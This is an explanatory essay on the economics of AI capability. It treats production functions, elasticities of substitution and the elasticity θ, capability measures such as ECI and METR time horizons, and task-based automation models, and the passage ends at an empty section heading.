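# The economic returns to AI capability: production functions, threshold effects and the calibration of the elasticity

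## What is a production function, and what would an elasticity of 1.3 say?

The economic returns to AI capability are the gains in output that follow when AI systems get better at what they do. Economists study them with tools first built for machinery, land and schooling. They write down a production function, which describes how inputs combine to make output, and then ask how much output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The answer is a single number called an elasticity. Forecasts of economic growth and arguments about how much to spend on training larger models both assume some value for it, though the people who make them often don't state that value.

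*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, found "little direct evidence" of how strongly a country's output responds to AI capability. A figure such as 1.3 is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires some idea of what would follow if it were true.

### Inputs, output and scale

A production function gives the output that a firm or an economy can produce from any amounts of its inputs. A bakery's inputs are ovens, flour and bakers' hours. For a country, economists usually reduce the inputs to two, physical capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and human labour L, and write Y = F(K, L), where Y is output. This loses a lot of detail, since K adds up lathes and office blocks as if they were the same thing, but it lets economists describe how the economy responds to change with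 a few parameters.

The most familiar version is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

A stands for everything that raises output without extra capital or labour. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, is the output elasticity of capital. It is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one per cent and nothing else changes. For any input X, the output elasticity is (∂Y/∂X) · (X/Y), which is the slope of Y against X on logarithmic axes. A power function has a constant slope on these axes, equal to its exponent, so the exponent on capital is also its output elasticity.

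*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, uses a capital share of 33 per cent, so we can set α to one third. Doubling a country's capital (its machines and buildings) while its workforce stays the same then raises output by 26 per cent, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A second doubling adds another 26 per cent but takes twice as much new capital. Each extra unit of capital therefore adds less output than the one before, which economists describe as a falling marginal product of capital.

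Economists infer α from spending. A firm minimizing its costs keeps buying each input until the last dollar spent on any of them yields the same extra output. At that point, each input's price is proportional to its marginal product, so spending on an input is proportional to its marginal product times its quantity. If doubling all inputs doubles output, these products sum to Y across all inputs, and each input's share of total spending equals its output elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues set out this algebra and rely on it for AI research budgets. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, likewise treat α as the share of payments that goes to capital.

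The condition in that argument, that doubling all inputs doubles output, is called constant returns to scale. Cobb–Douglas has this property because its exponents sum to one. The usual justification is replication, since two identical factories with identical staff should make twice as much as one. Under constant returns, the elasticities of all inputs sum to one, so no input can have an elasticity above one unless another input reduces output. This rules out an elasticity of 1.3 for capital or labour in such a function.

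An elasticity above 1 is possible for capability because a new factory can run the same AI model as the old one, so replicating production does not require doubling capability. Output can then be written as Y = C^θ · F(K, L), where C is capability and θ, its output elasticity, can take any positive value. If θ is 1.3, doubling K and L together doubles output, and doubling C as well multiplies it by a further 2.46. The spending method that yields α cannot yield θ directly, because no firm buys capability by the unit and no national account has a line for it.

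### When one input can stand in for another

Cobb–Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is always exactly 1. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap one input for another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms choose when their relative price changes by one per cent. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker when σ is 0.5, and about 21 per cent more when σ is 2.

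The constant elasticity of substitution function, CES for short, lets σ take other values:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Cobb–Douglas is the case that the formula approaches as σ goes to 1. As σ grows without limit the inputs become perfect substitutes, and output is simply their weighted sum. Some arithmetic makes the stakes plain. Start an economy at K = L = 1 with a = ½, so that Y = 1 and the output elasticity of capital is 0.5. Then multiply its capital while labour stays put:

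| σ | Y when K = 10 | Y when K = 100 | Output elasticity of capital when K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.91 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 0.99 |

With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much capital the economy has. Economists call inputs with σ below 1 gross complements, and those with σ above 1 gross substitutes. When inputs are complements, the scarce one limits output. Aghion and colleagues describe a CES economy of this sort as having a "weak link" production function, in which growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A task or input that limits output in this way is called a bottleneck.

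Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is no greater than one today. They call AI "transformative" only if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. If the two were perfect substitutes, building more machines would be enough to sustain exponential growth, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

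σ and θ measure different things, and one could be 1.3 when the other is not. If σ between AI systems and human workers were 1.3, the two would be mild substitutes, so firms would shift towards AI as it got cheaper, and its share of their spending would gradually rise. If θ were 1.3, a one per cent gain in capability would raise output by 1.3 per cent.

The last column of figures shows that the output elasticity of capital stays constant as capital grows only if σ = 1. It falls towards zero if σ is lower and rises towards one if σ is higher. Treating the output elasticity as constant therefore assumes that σ = 1, and treating θ as constant makes a similar assumption about substitution. If better AI runs into work that it cannot do and that firms cannot do without, θ will shrink as C rises, whatever its initial value.

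### The quality of an AI system and the quantity of it

A company can get more from AI by using a better model or by running more of the same one. The word capability covers only the former. It means how well a system performs, as distinct from how many copies of it are at work. The number of copies depends on inference compute, I, which is the computing power that runs finished models. (Training compute, T, is what developers spend on producing a model in the first place.)

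Cunningham and colleagues model AI research by combining inference compute (I) and capability (C) into a number of effective AI workers, N = I · C^γ. Doubling inference compute doubles N. Doubling capability multiplies N by 2^γ, which has the same effect as using 2^γ times as much inference compute.

An estimate of θ from sales or output has to separate the effect of C from the effect of I. Suppose a developer launches a better model and its customers run it three times as much. Their output rises, partly because C is higher and partly because I is. An analyst who attributes the whole rise to capability will overstate θ, which measures the effect of C with I and every other input held fixed.

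Unlike compute, which is counted in operations, capability has no countable unit, so researchers mostly rely on two substitutes. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It combines results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, chosen by Epoch AI, into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100 per cent as capability exceeds difficulty and falling towards 0 as difficulty exceeds capability.

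Rescaling or shifting all the ECI scores leaves the fit equally good, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful on such a scale but ratios are not, so "one per cent more ECI" has no meaning. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues define C as e raised to the power of ECI before they discuss elasticities.

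The other measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

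A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do all two-hour work. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

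The two measures are closely correlated. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Neither is the one true scale, though, and θ depends on which one an analyst uses. Even equal ratios of hours may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

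### The arithmetic of 1.3

If capability C has an agreed unit, and output Y is proportional to C^θ when every other input is fixed, then doubling capability multiplies output by 2^θ, whatever the starting point. The marginal product of capability is θ · Y/C, so doubling capability multiplies it by 2^(θ−1).

| θ | Output after one doubling of C | After three doublings | Change in marginal product per doubling |
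|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 4.3 | −19% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 8 | none |
| 1.3 | × 2.46 | × 14.9 | +23% |

The last column shows what people mean, or should mean, by an accelerating marginal value of intelligence, which requires θ to be above 1. Suppose a firm makes 100 units of output at C = 1, with θ at 1.3. Raising C to 2 adds 146 units, raising it from 2 to 3 adds 171, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 189. With θ at 0.7, the same steps add 62, 53 and 48. Output still grows substantially, and a buyer might pay well for every step, but each step is worth less than the one before.

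An elasticity above 1 does not by itself make economic growth accelerate. If capability rises by 10 per cent a year and θ is 1.3, output rises by about 13 per cent a year, every year. For growth to speed up, capability itself has to grow at an increasing rate. Cunningham and colleagues study when that could happen. Their condition also involves an elasticity greater than 1, but theirs measures how much the existing stock of improvements in AI algorithms speeds up the discovery of new ones. A high θ could strengthen this feedback loop, because the extra output could fund more computing power, but on its own it is not evidence that the loop exists.

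The elasticity also depends on whose output Y measures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of one AI firm. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so they can differ greatly between the two. Suppose the output of software teams responds to capability with an elasticity of 1.3, and software accounts for 5 per cent of an economy's costs. By the spending rule, a one per cent rise in software output raises total output by 0.05 per cent. If software is the only channel, a one per cent gain in capability then raises GDP by 1.3 × 0.05, or 0.065 per cent. An elasticity of 1.3 for software teams is therefore consistent with one a twentieth as large for the whole economy.

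Whether θ is above or below 1 may therefore differ between a task, a firm and an economy, and θ may not be constant at all. On logarithmic axes, a constant θ gives a straight line, but bottlenecks in an economy would make the curve flatten. A capability-threshold effect, where AI becomes much more useful once it passes the level that some job demands, would make the curve steepen for a stretch. An analyst who measured the slope only on that stretch might find 1.3 and wrongly assume the same slope beyond it.

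A firm can give a better model to half of its staff, keep everything else the same, and compare what each half produces. This measures θ for those tasks over that range of capability. No one can run such a trial on a whole economy, so any estimate of θ for GDP has to come from smaller measurements and assumptions about how to combine them.

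## How can AI capability be written as a single term in a production function?

The first of those assumptions is where C goes in the equation. Capability can multiply the output of the whole economy, the work AI systems do, or only the tasks already automated. The formula for θ differs in each case, so two economists who agreed on every fact about AI could still report different elasticities.

### A multiplier on the whole economy

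The simplest choice is the form used earlier, Y = C^θ · F(K, L), in which capability C is part of what A represents in a Cobb–Douglas function. Higher capability raises the whole production function, so the same machines and workers produce more, whereas extra capital moves an economy along the function.

The argument for this form comes from the history of general-purpose technologies, inventions that almost every industry comes to use. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, compares AI with electricity, which brought its greatest benefits by raising productivity across nearly all industries, not through the electricity industry itself. The essay also classes AI as capital, because firms invest in it, and as synthetic labour, because it does cognitive work that people used to do. Those descriptions suggest other equations, in which AI is one input among several.

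Multiplying all output by a capability term also implies that a better model raises a hairdresser's output by the same percentage as a software team's. In practice, θ therefore has to reflect both how widely firms use AI and how much they gain from it. If more firms adopt an unchanged model, output rises but C does not, so an analyst fitting this equation has to attribute the rise to something else.

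Because no theory determines θ, modellers sometimes just pick a value. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the Chinese and American economies, sets an "AI enhancement elasticity" at 0.35, the midpoint of a projection that generative AI will add between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent a year to labour productivity by 2040. But that midpoint is a growth rate, and converting it to an elasticity requires dividing it by the growth rate of capability, which the paper's explanation of the value does not include.

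### A quality adjustment on AI workers

Cunningham and colleagues put capability inside the count of effective AI workers, N = I · C^γ. If N is one input alongside capital and labour, output is Y = F(K, L, N). A one per cent gain in capability raises N by γ per cent, and each extra per cent of N raises output by N's own elasticity. By the spending rule for inputs, that elasticity equals the share of costs that goes on inference compute. So:

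θ = γ × (inference share of costs)

Cunningham and colleagues derive this for AI research, where N is an input alongside human researchers and the computing power for experiments. Applying it to GDP goes beyond their derivation, but the algebra is the same.

The formula puts a tight limit on θ because a better model improves only the part of production that AI does. If inference makes up 10 per cent of a firm's costs and γ is 1, θ is 0.1 and doubling capability raises output by about 7 per cent. At the same cost share, θ would exceed 1 only if γ exceeded 10.

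Data on the cost share are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found none on what AI companies spend on inference for their own research. The spending rule also assumes that firms already buy the right amount of inference. If they are still working out how much to use, the share reflects what they believe AI is worth.

The formula N = I · C^γ also assumes that more copies of a model can always make up for lower capability. With γ at 1, two copies of a model do the work of one copy of a model twice as capable. That may be roughly true of sorting invoices, but not of a problem that the weaker model can't solve in any number of attempts.

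A similar limit appears in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). The productivity of AI multiplies the stock of AI capital, which amounts to setting γ at 1. AI capital and human labour form a CES composite, which combines with ordinary capital in a Cobb–Douglas function. The implied elasticity is θ = (1−α) · s, where s is AI's share of the composite. If α is one third and AI makes up 15 per cent of the composite, θ is 0.1. With the same α, θ could not exceed two thirds even if AI did all the work that people now do. As AI improves, both s and θ rise if AI and labour are substitutes and fall if they are complements.

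### A multiplier on tasks that machines already do

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, starts from an economy in which machines do a share m of all tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so ρ is negative. Leaving out general technical progress, output is:

Y = [m^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−m)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Nayebi keeps m fixed, so AI takes on no new tasks, and multiplies the machine term by C^(1−ρ), where C = 1 represents automation before AI. Nayebi rejects the more obvious step of replacing K with C · K because capability would then enter as C^ρ. With ρ negative, its effect would fade as C grew, so AI would look least important where tasks are hardest to substitute for one another.

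Under this equation, however, output falls when capability rises. Because ρ is negative, the outer exponent 1/ρ is also negative, so anything that enlarges the bracket reduces Y. Differentiating gives θ = −s/(1−σ), where s is the machine term's share of the bracket. Suppose σ = 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and K and L are set so that output is 1 when C is 1. Doubling capability then cuts output to 0.4. If C instead multiplies capital directly, the same doubling raises output to 1.33, and θ equals s, which is 0.5 at C = 1.

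Nayebi's long-run condition has the same implication. For output to stay on trend while capability grows, capital has to grow by a factor of C^(1/(1−σ)). At the paper's central σ of 0.66, each doubling of capability therefore requires nearly eight times as much capital.

This happens because C · m acts like a larger share of tasks. The same capital has to cover more tasks, while people still have as many to do. The fading that Nayebi wanted to avoid is part of complementarity, because when machines get better at their half of the work, the other half limits output. In the example with C multiplying capital, output can never exceed 2.

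The choice also changes who gains. Nayebi's central estimate is that AI must become five to seven times as productive as it is today before taxes on its owners could fund a transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP. That estimate relies on the machine owners' share of income rising with C. In the example, doubling C raises their share from 50 to 80 per cent in Nayebi's version but lowers it from 50 to 33 per cent when C multiplies capital.

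### Train once, deploy many

All these forms need a unit for C. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving C out and writing AI output as a function f(T, I) of training compute and inference compute, both of which can be counted in arithmetic operations. Its argument rests on the fact that a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas training a doctor produces only one doctor.

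Epoch AI makes two assumptions. One is that output is proportional to inference compute, because twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. This means that f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g. The other is that a developer can always trade training compute for inference compute at a constant rate. Dividing training compute by any factor x, while multiplying inference compute by x^c, leaves output unchanged:

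f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

The exponent c is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute that one more order of magnitude of training compute saves. Since the trade works for any x, we can set x equal to T:

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c

Because the last step uses proportionality and g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling inference compute doubles output, doubling training compute multiplies it by 2^c, and doubling both multiplies it by 2^(1+c).

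Epoch AI illustrates this with c = 1 and a developer that uses 10^26 operations for training and the same number for inference. Doubling either training or inference compute doubles output, and doubling both quadruples output with only twice the total compute.

Here f measures a physical quantity, such as lines of code of a given quality, and Epoch AI sets price effects aside. Four times as much code would probably not sell for four times as much money. (Epoch AI goes on to model an economy in which AI systems make more chips, and growth accelerates.)

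Reading c as θ would be a mistake. Suppose capability C grows with training compute T as T^q. Then I · T^c equals I · C^(c/q), which is Cunningham and colleagues' N with γ = c/q. They estimate q at about 6.5 when C is e raised to the power of ECI, so a value of c between 1 and 2 gives a γ of only 0.15 to 0.3. On a scale where capability is proportional to training compute, the same evidence would give a γ between 1 and 2.

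*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models developers as combining compute and data to produce capability, with an exponent set at exactly 1.3. Doubling both inputs therefore multiplies the new capability by 2^1.3, or 2.46. This exponent describes how developers make capability, though it is easy to mistake for θ. A separate parameter governs how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and Zhang justify 1.3 by saying that the value of intelligence accelerates as models cross thresholds such as learning to reason or code, but they cite no measurement that yields the number.

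### How large is c, and where does the trade-off stop?

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty". The figure comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, who studied several ways of exchanging one kind of compute for the other. Dividing the inference range by the training range for each technique gives a rough average c:

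| Technique | Range in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Range in inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Searching through possible moves in a board game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (deleting a model's least useful connections and retraining it) | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Making many attempts, where checking is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
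| Making many attempts, where checking is cheap | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

Doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by 3 at the bottom of this range and by 8 at the top. The top value applies to tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically relevant tasks were like this. Coding has become a much larger use of AI since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

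The evidence also suggests that c is not constant. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that weak players could replace one order of magnitude of training compute with 1.6 of inference. Among strong players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training replaced only 1.1 of inference, which puts c at about 0.7. Close to perfect play, the trade-off disappeared. Their rules of thumb for language models also depend on the direction of the trade. Cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two more of inference, while cutting inference by one requires one to two more of training. A developer adding training compute would therefore get a c between 0.5 and 1, and the increasing-returns argument depends on growth in training compute.

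Newer estimates fall in much the same range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In the example behind that figure, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models with ten times the training needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Larger models also use more compute per token, so the saving in inference compute is probably less than 1.2 orders of magnitude.

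Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range equivalent to a c of 1 to 2, but it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds little independent support. The estimate is lower for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a comparison of charts in which 100 times more inference raised scores on a mathematics competition as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which makes c about 0.5 for this kind of training. Its author is wary of the result because the charts have no numbers on their horizontal axes and only a few data points.

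How developers divide their compute is also evidence about c. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer reaches a given performance with the least compute by spending c times as much on training as on inference. If c is 1, a developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could get the same result by spending 10 on each, a fifth of the total. At the time of that analysis, OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. Models had about 10 trillion tokens of training data, and each training token took roughly three times as much compute to process as a generated one. Training and inference therefore used similar amounts of compute, as expected if c is near 1, but these counts are so rough that they would fit a c of 0.5 or 2 almost as well.

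Every technique in the table also works only over a few orders of magnitude. The derivation requires a much wider range, because setting x equal to T extends the trade-off down to one unit of training compute. Epoch AI therefore offers a second version, in which the trade-off has to hold only while the ratio of training to inference compute stays within fixed bounds.

Suppose c is 1, training compute must be between one and four times inference compute, and we start with 4 units of training and 1 of inference. Moving to 2 units of each leaves output unchanged. Cutting inference from 2 units to half a unit then divides output by four. Halving both kinds of compute from their starting levels has therefore cut output to a quarter, so there are still increasing returns even though training and inference can be traded off only within a narrow range.

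Even within such a band, increasing returns can't last forever. If doubling compute always more than doubled the number of tokens, compute per token would keep falling and eventually drop below a single operation. Epoch AI concludes that each product has a level of training compute beyond which more training no longer helps, and that I · T^c holds only for some number of doublings before that level.

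### Models that count only the quantity of AI

Many economists leave capability out and treat AI as a stock of equipment. In *The Future of Work and Capital*, Stiefenhofer (2025) puts four inputs into one CES function: human labour, ordinary capital, and the labour and capital of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task). The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same for every pair of inputs, so AI replaces human labour exactly as easily as it replaces ordinary capital.

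Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, allow the elasticities to differ by nesting one CES function inside another. College-educated workers and equipment form a composite X. AI capital joins X to form a bundle B:

B = [μ · X^λ + (1−μ) · K_AI^λ]^(1/λ)

B then combines with the labour of workers without degrees, and the result combines with buildings. The estimated elasticities of substitution are:

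| Inputs | σ |
|---|---|
| College-educated workers and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI capital and the composite X | 0.89 |
| The bundle B and workers without degrees | 2.7 |

AI is therefore a mild complement to skilled workers and their equipment. When Luduvice and Pinheiro re-estimated the model on resampled data, the figure for AI stayed below 1 every time.

The data behind that figure are mostly about computers. National accounts have no series for AI capital, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use American investment in computers and peripherals as a proxy, and apply the conditions specific to AI from 2013. Most of those years came before ChatGPT. Their price index for AI chips, which adjusts for speed, memory and power, fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. The index helps to identify the 0.89, but a chip's price and features don't measure the quality of the model running on it.

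In this framework, two data centres with identical chips count as the same amount of AI capital even if one runs a far better model. Better software can enter only through general productivity or through AI's weight in the bundle, 1−μ, which is about 2.4 per cent. When Luduvice and Pinheiro double that weight in a simulation, long-run output falls by 1.9 per cent, because a larger weight on a scarce input makes the shortage matter more, as in Nayebi's model. Halving the price of AI capital instead raises output by 1 per cent, and making both changes leaves it almost unchanged.

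The model does imply that output has an elasticity of about 0.013 with respect to the quantity of AI capital, because payments for that capital make up 1.3 per cent of output. The cheaper chips raise AI capital by 89 per cent, which at that elasticity adds 0.8 per cent to output, close to the simulated 1 per cent. If capability C multiplied AI capital by C^γ, θ would be 0.013 · γ, so a θ of 1.3 would require a γ of 100.

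### What a single power term takes for granted

Writing C^θ treats capability as one number, but Cunningham and colleagues consider an economy with two: a narrow capability for improving AI algorithms and a broad one for producing everything else. Narrow capability could improve quickly on tasks that are easy to check while broad capability and GDP barely rise. An analyst who measured a single C mostly on such tasks would then overestimate growth. One solution they mention is to define broad capability by its economic value, so that output is proportional to it. θ is then 1 by definition, and the uncertainty moves to how fast this kind of capability improves.

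A power term also keeps θ the same at every level of C, which few of the other forms do. Suppose AI accounts for 10 per cent of output at the start, γ is 1 and capability then rises tenfold while all other inputs stay fixed:

| Where capability enters | θ at the start | θ after a tenfold rise in C |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI workers, σ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Quality of AI workers, σ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
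| Quality of AI workers, σ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Nayebi's machine term, σ = 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.83 |

Only the σ = 1 row behaves like a power term. An economist who estimated θ at the start would get 0.10 in each of the first three rows, so could not tell from that estimate which row the economy would follow.

The remaining assumption is that no bottleneck limits the gains from capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI research, in which an algorithm has two necessary parts and its total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If the parts start out using equal amounts, a one per cent gain in the efficiency of one part raises overall efficiency by half a per cent. Once that part is 100 times more efficient, another one per cent gain adds only a hundredth of a per cent. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until the other part improves. With a constant θ of 1.3 there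 is no such stall, and each 70 per cent rise in capability doubles what the same farms, lorries and workers produce.

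## What changes when capability works by automating tasks?

Machines can end a stall of this kind by taking over the work that causes it. An equation in which capability acts only as a multiplier cannot capture this, because the set of tasks that machines do is fixed. Task-based models treat output as the combined result of many tasks, such as tilling soil or checking invoices, and calculate which are done by people and which by machines. AI can then raise output by getting better at the tasks it already does or by taking over tasks that people used to do. These have very different effects on θ, and most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over how fast AI will take over tasks from people.

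### From Zeira to weak links

Later work builds on a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, output is a Cobb–Douglas product of tasks:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

The exponents sum to one. One worker makes one unit of any task that still needs people, and one unit of capital makes one unit of any task that machines can do. If firms allocate capital and labour optimally across tasks, the production function reduces to the familiar Cobb-Douglas form, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), but α is now the sum of the exponents on the tasks that machines do.

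Automation raises α. If people save a constant share of their income, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 per cent a year, raising α from one third to one half speeds up growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent. If capability C multiplies the productivity of machines at the tasks they do, output becomes A · (C·K)^α · L^(1−α), so θ equals α. θ stays constant while the list of tasks machines do is fixed, and it reaches 1 only when machines do every task.

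Zeira's model implies that automation raises growth rates and capital's share of income. Machines have been taking over work since the Industrial Revolution, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead explained the stability by setting σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1.

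With σ below 1, the model produces Baumol's cost disease. As farms became more productive, food got cheaper, but people didn't buy enough extra food to make up for the lower price, so farming's share of GDP shrank. Better or more plentiful machines likewise reduce capital's share of income, while automating more tasks increases it. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and capital's share rises from zero and settles at about a third, even though people end up doing a tiny fraction of the tasks.

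If C multiplies the productivity of capital in that economy, θ equals capital's share of income. θ is stable only because the effects of machines improving and of machines spreading to new tasks happen to cancel out. If machines improved faster than they spread to new tasks, θ would fall.

### Getting better at the same tasks

A small example shows how quickly it can fall. Suppose AI does tasks with a combined weight of 0.3, people do the rest, and σ is 0.5. If every input except capability is fixed at 1, the CES function becomes:

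Y = 1 / (0.3/C + 0.7)

| Capability C | Output Y | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.004 |
| no limit | 1.43 | 0 |

In this model, the elasticity θ equals the AI tasks' share of income, (0.3/C) / (0.3/C + 0.7), so it falls as C rises instead of being a fixed exponent on C. An economist who measured θ at the start and assumed it was constant would predict that a tenfold gain in capability doubles output, but in this economy it raises output by 37 per cent.

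Computers offer a historical parallel. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. By the spending rule, that share is the output elasticity of computing. It fell even though firms were finding new uses for computers, which should have raised it.

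Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling of 1.43 in the example is this formula with s at 0.3 and σ at 0.5. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, and as a rough guess at the work that a person with a computer could do remotely, Jones and Tonetti take half of all pay, or a third of GDP:

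| σ between tasks | Gain in GDP from infinitely good software production | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ. Nobody has measured σ between tasks for a whole economy, so they rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper bounds, because firms facing higher wages can also hand whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The estimates come from past machinery, though. In the table, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the gain from cognitive work more than ten times as large.

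### Taking on more tasks

Output has a ceiling in the example because people still do 70 per cent of the work. Suppose AI takes over more tasks, so that its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and each new task gets as much computing power as the old ones. If C is 1, AI is no better than a person, so handing over the tasks adds nothing. If C is 10, output rises from 1.37 to 2.17, and the ceiling rises from 1.43 to 2.5. Output rises further, to about 3.5, if the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones.

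Jones and Tonetti use this reasoning to account for past growth. In their model, the productivity of machines and of people varies by task. A firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

Jones and Tonetti measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain. This productivity growth equals a baseline, which covers improvements in people and everything else, plus capital's share of income times the gap between how fast machines and people improve. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 35 per cent. They estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a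 year faster than people. Almost all the growth therefore came from machines improving at the tasks they did.

Those gains depended on machines taking on more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but only at the tasks they did in 1950. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared, and capital's share of income, which was 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. If machines had instead been limited to the tasks they did in 1987, at least 20 per cent of productivity growth since then would have disappeared in computer manufacturing, and about half in software and retail.

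The count of automated tasks is the weakest part of this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of each task machines did in different years. For private business, the automated share rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement" and test what happens if the true pace of automation was half as fast. The estimated lead of machines over people then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. Freezing automation in 1950 removes 57 per cent of growth if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, and the second figure implies that productivity would have fallen.

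These numbers suggest that a capability measure has to record both what AI can newly do and how well it does familiar things. A model that doubles its speed at writing code and one that learns to run a warehouse might gain the same number of points on an index but would have different effects on output.

### Two simulated futures

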